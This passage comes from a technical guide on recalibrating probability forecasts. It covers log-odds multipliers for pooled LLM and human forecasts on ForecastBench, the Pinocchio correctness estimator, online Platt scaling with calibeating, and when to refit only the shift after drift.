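Pooled forecasts often need a multiplier above 1 because forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start from even odds and each finds a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds, so both say 0.75. Their average is 0.75, but someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 9 and say 0.9, which requires multiplying the average's log-odds by 2. If both people had read the same article, the right multiplier would be 1. The correct value depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, so there is no reason to expect one number to suit every pool.

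Alur and colleagues took √3 from a 2022 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts' estimates. They chose not to fit the number, to avoid overfitting to the benchmarks, but reported what fitting would have done on one set of ForecastBench questions.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Fixed multiplier of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
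| Platt scaling, fitted on a different benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic, fitted on a different benchmark | 0.1134 |

Ordinary overfitting seems to be a minor concern here. Maps fitted on the same benchmark were scored leave-one-out, so no question influenced its own correction, and fitting still scored slightly better than the fixed map. The best multiplier in hindsight, 2.27, would have improved the score a little further.

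Moving between benchmarks reduced the improvement much more. Platt scaling kept only about half its improvement when it was fitted on questions from another benchmark, and isotonic recalibration kept about a seventh. A fixed √3 also comes from elsewhere, and it did well because it happened to be close enough to the right value for this system.

A multiplier would also have improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on these questions, and the best one was 1.72. The fault that the correction repairs may therefore not be peculiar to language models. A median of many people's forecasts and a probability based on ten agents' research are both pooled forecasts, and pooling alone could make them too cautious.

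### The same multiplier a year later

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied a scale of √3 to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. This time the Brier score got worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The rise could be chance. A rough calculation puts its standard error at about 0.0025 if the questions are independent, but the true figure is larger because the test set includes some questions several times with different resolution dates. Still, an improvement as large as the earlier 0.0064 should have been visible, and there was no sign of one.

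Multiplying the log-odds by √3 can make forecasts worse even when they are somewhat too cautious. If the right multiplier for a forecast of 0.8 is 1.3, the true frequency is 0.858. The original forecast is then 0.058 too low, while multiplying by √3 gives 0.917, which is 0.059 too high. So when the right multiplier is below about 1.3, leaving the forecasts alone gives a better Brier score.

The two tests differed in several ways, and the most important may be the number of runs behind each forecast. Single runs of GPT-5.1 scored 0.1517 before recalibration. Averaging ten runs lowered the score to 0.1417 without any recalibration, which implies that runs on the same question vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.1. This variation spreads the forecasts out without separating the outcomes, so it lowers the correct scale.

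Suppose random variation accounts for a third of the variance in the log-odds of single runs, and forecasts without that variation would need a multiplier of 1.7. Single runs would then need a multiplier of only about 1.7 × 2/3 = 1.1, while an average of ten runs would need about 1.6. A multiplier of √3 would improve the average but make the single-run forecasts worse. The obvious way to check this explanation would be to measure the multiplier's effect on the ten-run average, which Yuan and colleagues did not report.

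The model and the questions had also changed, and the change in questions could matter because the best shift differs from source to source. GPT-5.1's prompt is a less likely cause. It included an instruction to be well calibrated and a warning that scoring penalises overconfidence. The warning should encourage hedging and make a multiplier above 1 *more* useful, but the instruction may have had a separate effect.

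The multiplier also made related forecasts less consistent. If a model assigns 0.6 to both an event and its opposite, the probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1, and multiplying the log-odds raises the total to 1.34. Across the test questions, the average squared error in these totals rose from 0.047 to 0.076.

The safest conclusion from the two tests is that the right multiplier depends on the system and the set of questions. It makes sense to estimate it from the system's resolved forecasts and to check it again after any change to the model, the prompt or the number of runs. Until there are outcomes, a value from another system is a reasonable starting guess.

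### A hundred labels from the new setting

A little new data can fix a large calibration error. *Pinocchio* tests this with a small model that reads a question and another language model's answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on answers from seven models to questions from 20 benchmarks.

On answers from four open models that were not among the seven, the ECE averaged 0.259. Fitting a map on 100 labelled answers from each new model cut this to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic recalibration. The AUC was already between 0.79 and 0.83, so the scores ranked answers well and the main problem was their probability scale.

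The researchers then left a whole group of subjects out of training and tested on it, and repeated this for four groups. With about 100 labels from each unseen domain, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, as mentioned earlier. Isotonic recalibration reached 0.080, so neither method was better in both tests.

Discrimination was worse on the unseen domains than on the unseen models, and recalibration did not restore it. The hidden-state score described earlier had a similar weakness on TruthfulQA. The loss in discrimination appeared when training included nothing from the domain, and new questions alone did not cause it. When *Pinocchio* left out five benchmarks at a time but kept others from related subjects, the AUC was 0.875 on the missing benchmarks and 0.877 on the rest.

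The researchers recommend recalibrating when only the probabilities are off, and further training when the ranking has got worse too.

### Updating the map as outcomes arrive

When outcomes come in continuously, the analyst can adjust a and b after each one instead of waiting for a new fitting set. Gupta and Ramdas call their version online Platt scaling. It starts from a = 1 and b = 0 and repeats these steps:

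1. Correct the next score with the current a and b. Call its original log-odds x and the corrected score q.
2. When the outcome y arrives, compute the gradient of the log loss, g = (q − y) · (x, 1).
3. Add the matrix g·gᵀ to a running total A, which starts at 100 times the identity matrix.
4. Replace (a, b) with (a, b) − 10 · A⁻¹g.

Another rule caps a² + b² at 100². The matrix A is used much like the Hessian in Newton's method. It grows with every case, so the steps get smaller.

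For example, suppose the first case has a score of 0.9 and turns out negative. Then g is (1.98, 0.90), and the update gives a = 0.81 and b = −0.09. A next score of 0.9 would then become 0.845. If the first case had been positive, a would have risen only to 1.02 and b to 0.01, because a score of 0.9 is already close to 1, the value for a positive case.

The method has a guarantee that holds however the data change. Suppose every score is between 0.01 and 0.99, and compare the updated map with the best *fixed* map that anyone could have chosen in hindsight, among those with a² + b² ≤ B². Over T cases, with B at least 1 and T at least 10, the total log loss of the updated map is higher by at most

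2(e^B + 10B) log T + 1

With B = 2, the limit is 468 for 5,000 cases, or 0.09 per case, which is too loose to be reassuring. For 100,000 cases it is 0.006 per case. The experiments allowed a much wider range for a and b and used step sizes chosen by trial, so little about them follows directly from this formula.

A small gap to the best fixed map also does not guarantee calibration, because the best fixed map may itself be poorly calibrated. For example, no fixed map fits well if the right scale is 0.5 for the first half of the data and 2 for the second. Even the best shift and scale will also be wrong if the true log-odds are a curved function of the classifier's log-odds.

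Gupta and Ramdas sorted four public datasets by features such as customers' age to create artificial drift. The online map had a lower calibration error than the original classifier, a map fitted once, and a map refitted every 100 or 500 cases. Periodic refitting came close on these datasets but did much worse in some simulations. Each refit used all past cases, so old data kept their full weight, and dropping the oldest cases might have helped. The online method has a milder form of the same problem. Its steps shrink over time, so it can be slow to react to a sudden change after a long stable period.

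The calibeating step corrects errors that the shift-and-scale map leaves. It sorts the online map's forecasts into bins of width 0.1. If the new forecast is 0.75, and 85% of earlier cases with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 turned out positive, the method outputs 0.85. This version, called tracking, can adapt to a bend or even a reversal in the relationship between forecasts and outcomes, and it had the lowest calibration error in every test. It gives all current forecasts in a bin the same value, but the loss of resolution was small.

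Tracking has no calibration guarantee, because an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome can always make it wrong by choosing "no" for forecasts above one half and "yes" for the rest. A second version, hedging, prevents this by sometimes choosing at random between two neighbouring values within each bin. With bins of width 0.1, hedging's expected calibration error after T cases is at most 0.05 + 20/√T, whatever the outcomes. This bound is 0.33 for 5,000 cases and 0.07 for a million.

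Few real settings have such an opponent, and the hedging method needs the classifier to make useful forecasts. When Gupta and Ramdas ran it on five years of rain records from Pittsburgh without a classifier, it ended up forecasting 0.35 every time, close to the 0.37 frequency of rain.

### What to monitor and when to refit only the shift

The first check is to compare the mean corrected score with the observed rate. With a base rate of 10%, the standard error of the difference is at most about 3 percentage points after 100 outcomes and 1.5 after 400, so a few hundred outcomes are enough to notice a halving of the rate. The analyst can then fit a new shift and scale to the corrected scores and check whether the shift is still close to 0 and the scale still close to 1.

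| What recent outcomes show | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Wrong mean, slope near 1, AUC steady | Refit the shift only |
| Slope clearly different from 1, straight calibration curve | Refit the shift and the scale |
| Errors that change sign across the range of scores after refitting | Try a more flexible map |
| AUC clearly lower | Look for missing or changed inputs, then consider retraining |

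The AUC can fall even when the risk at each score is unchanged. This can happen if a hospital starts seeing only high-risk patients, because the patients are more alike.

One model can need different recalibration for different outcomes. In *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a model based on age and stroke severity predicted that 87.5% of 8,003 new patients would survive 100 days, and 92.2% did. The slope was 0.975, so a new shift is enough. The slope was only 0.629 for the same model's predictions of independence after three months, and a new shift alone would have left those predictions much too extreme.

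With very few new outcomes, refitting only the shift is again safer, even if the scale may have changed too. If the analyst knows that the base rate has changed and has good reason to think nothing else has, the formula gives the new shift without any individual outcomes.

The outcomes used for refitting have to be representative. A company that checks only its model's least confident answers learns nothing about the confident ones. The problem is less obvious with forecasts, where a question such as "Will this happen by December?" can resolve "yes" in March but usually can't resolve "no" until December. Refitting in June on the questions resolved so far would make such events look far too common and push the shift up. Waiting until every question with the same deadline has resolved avoids this error.
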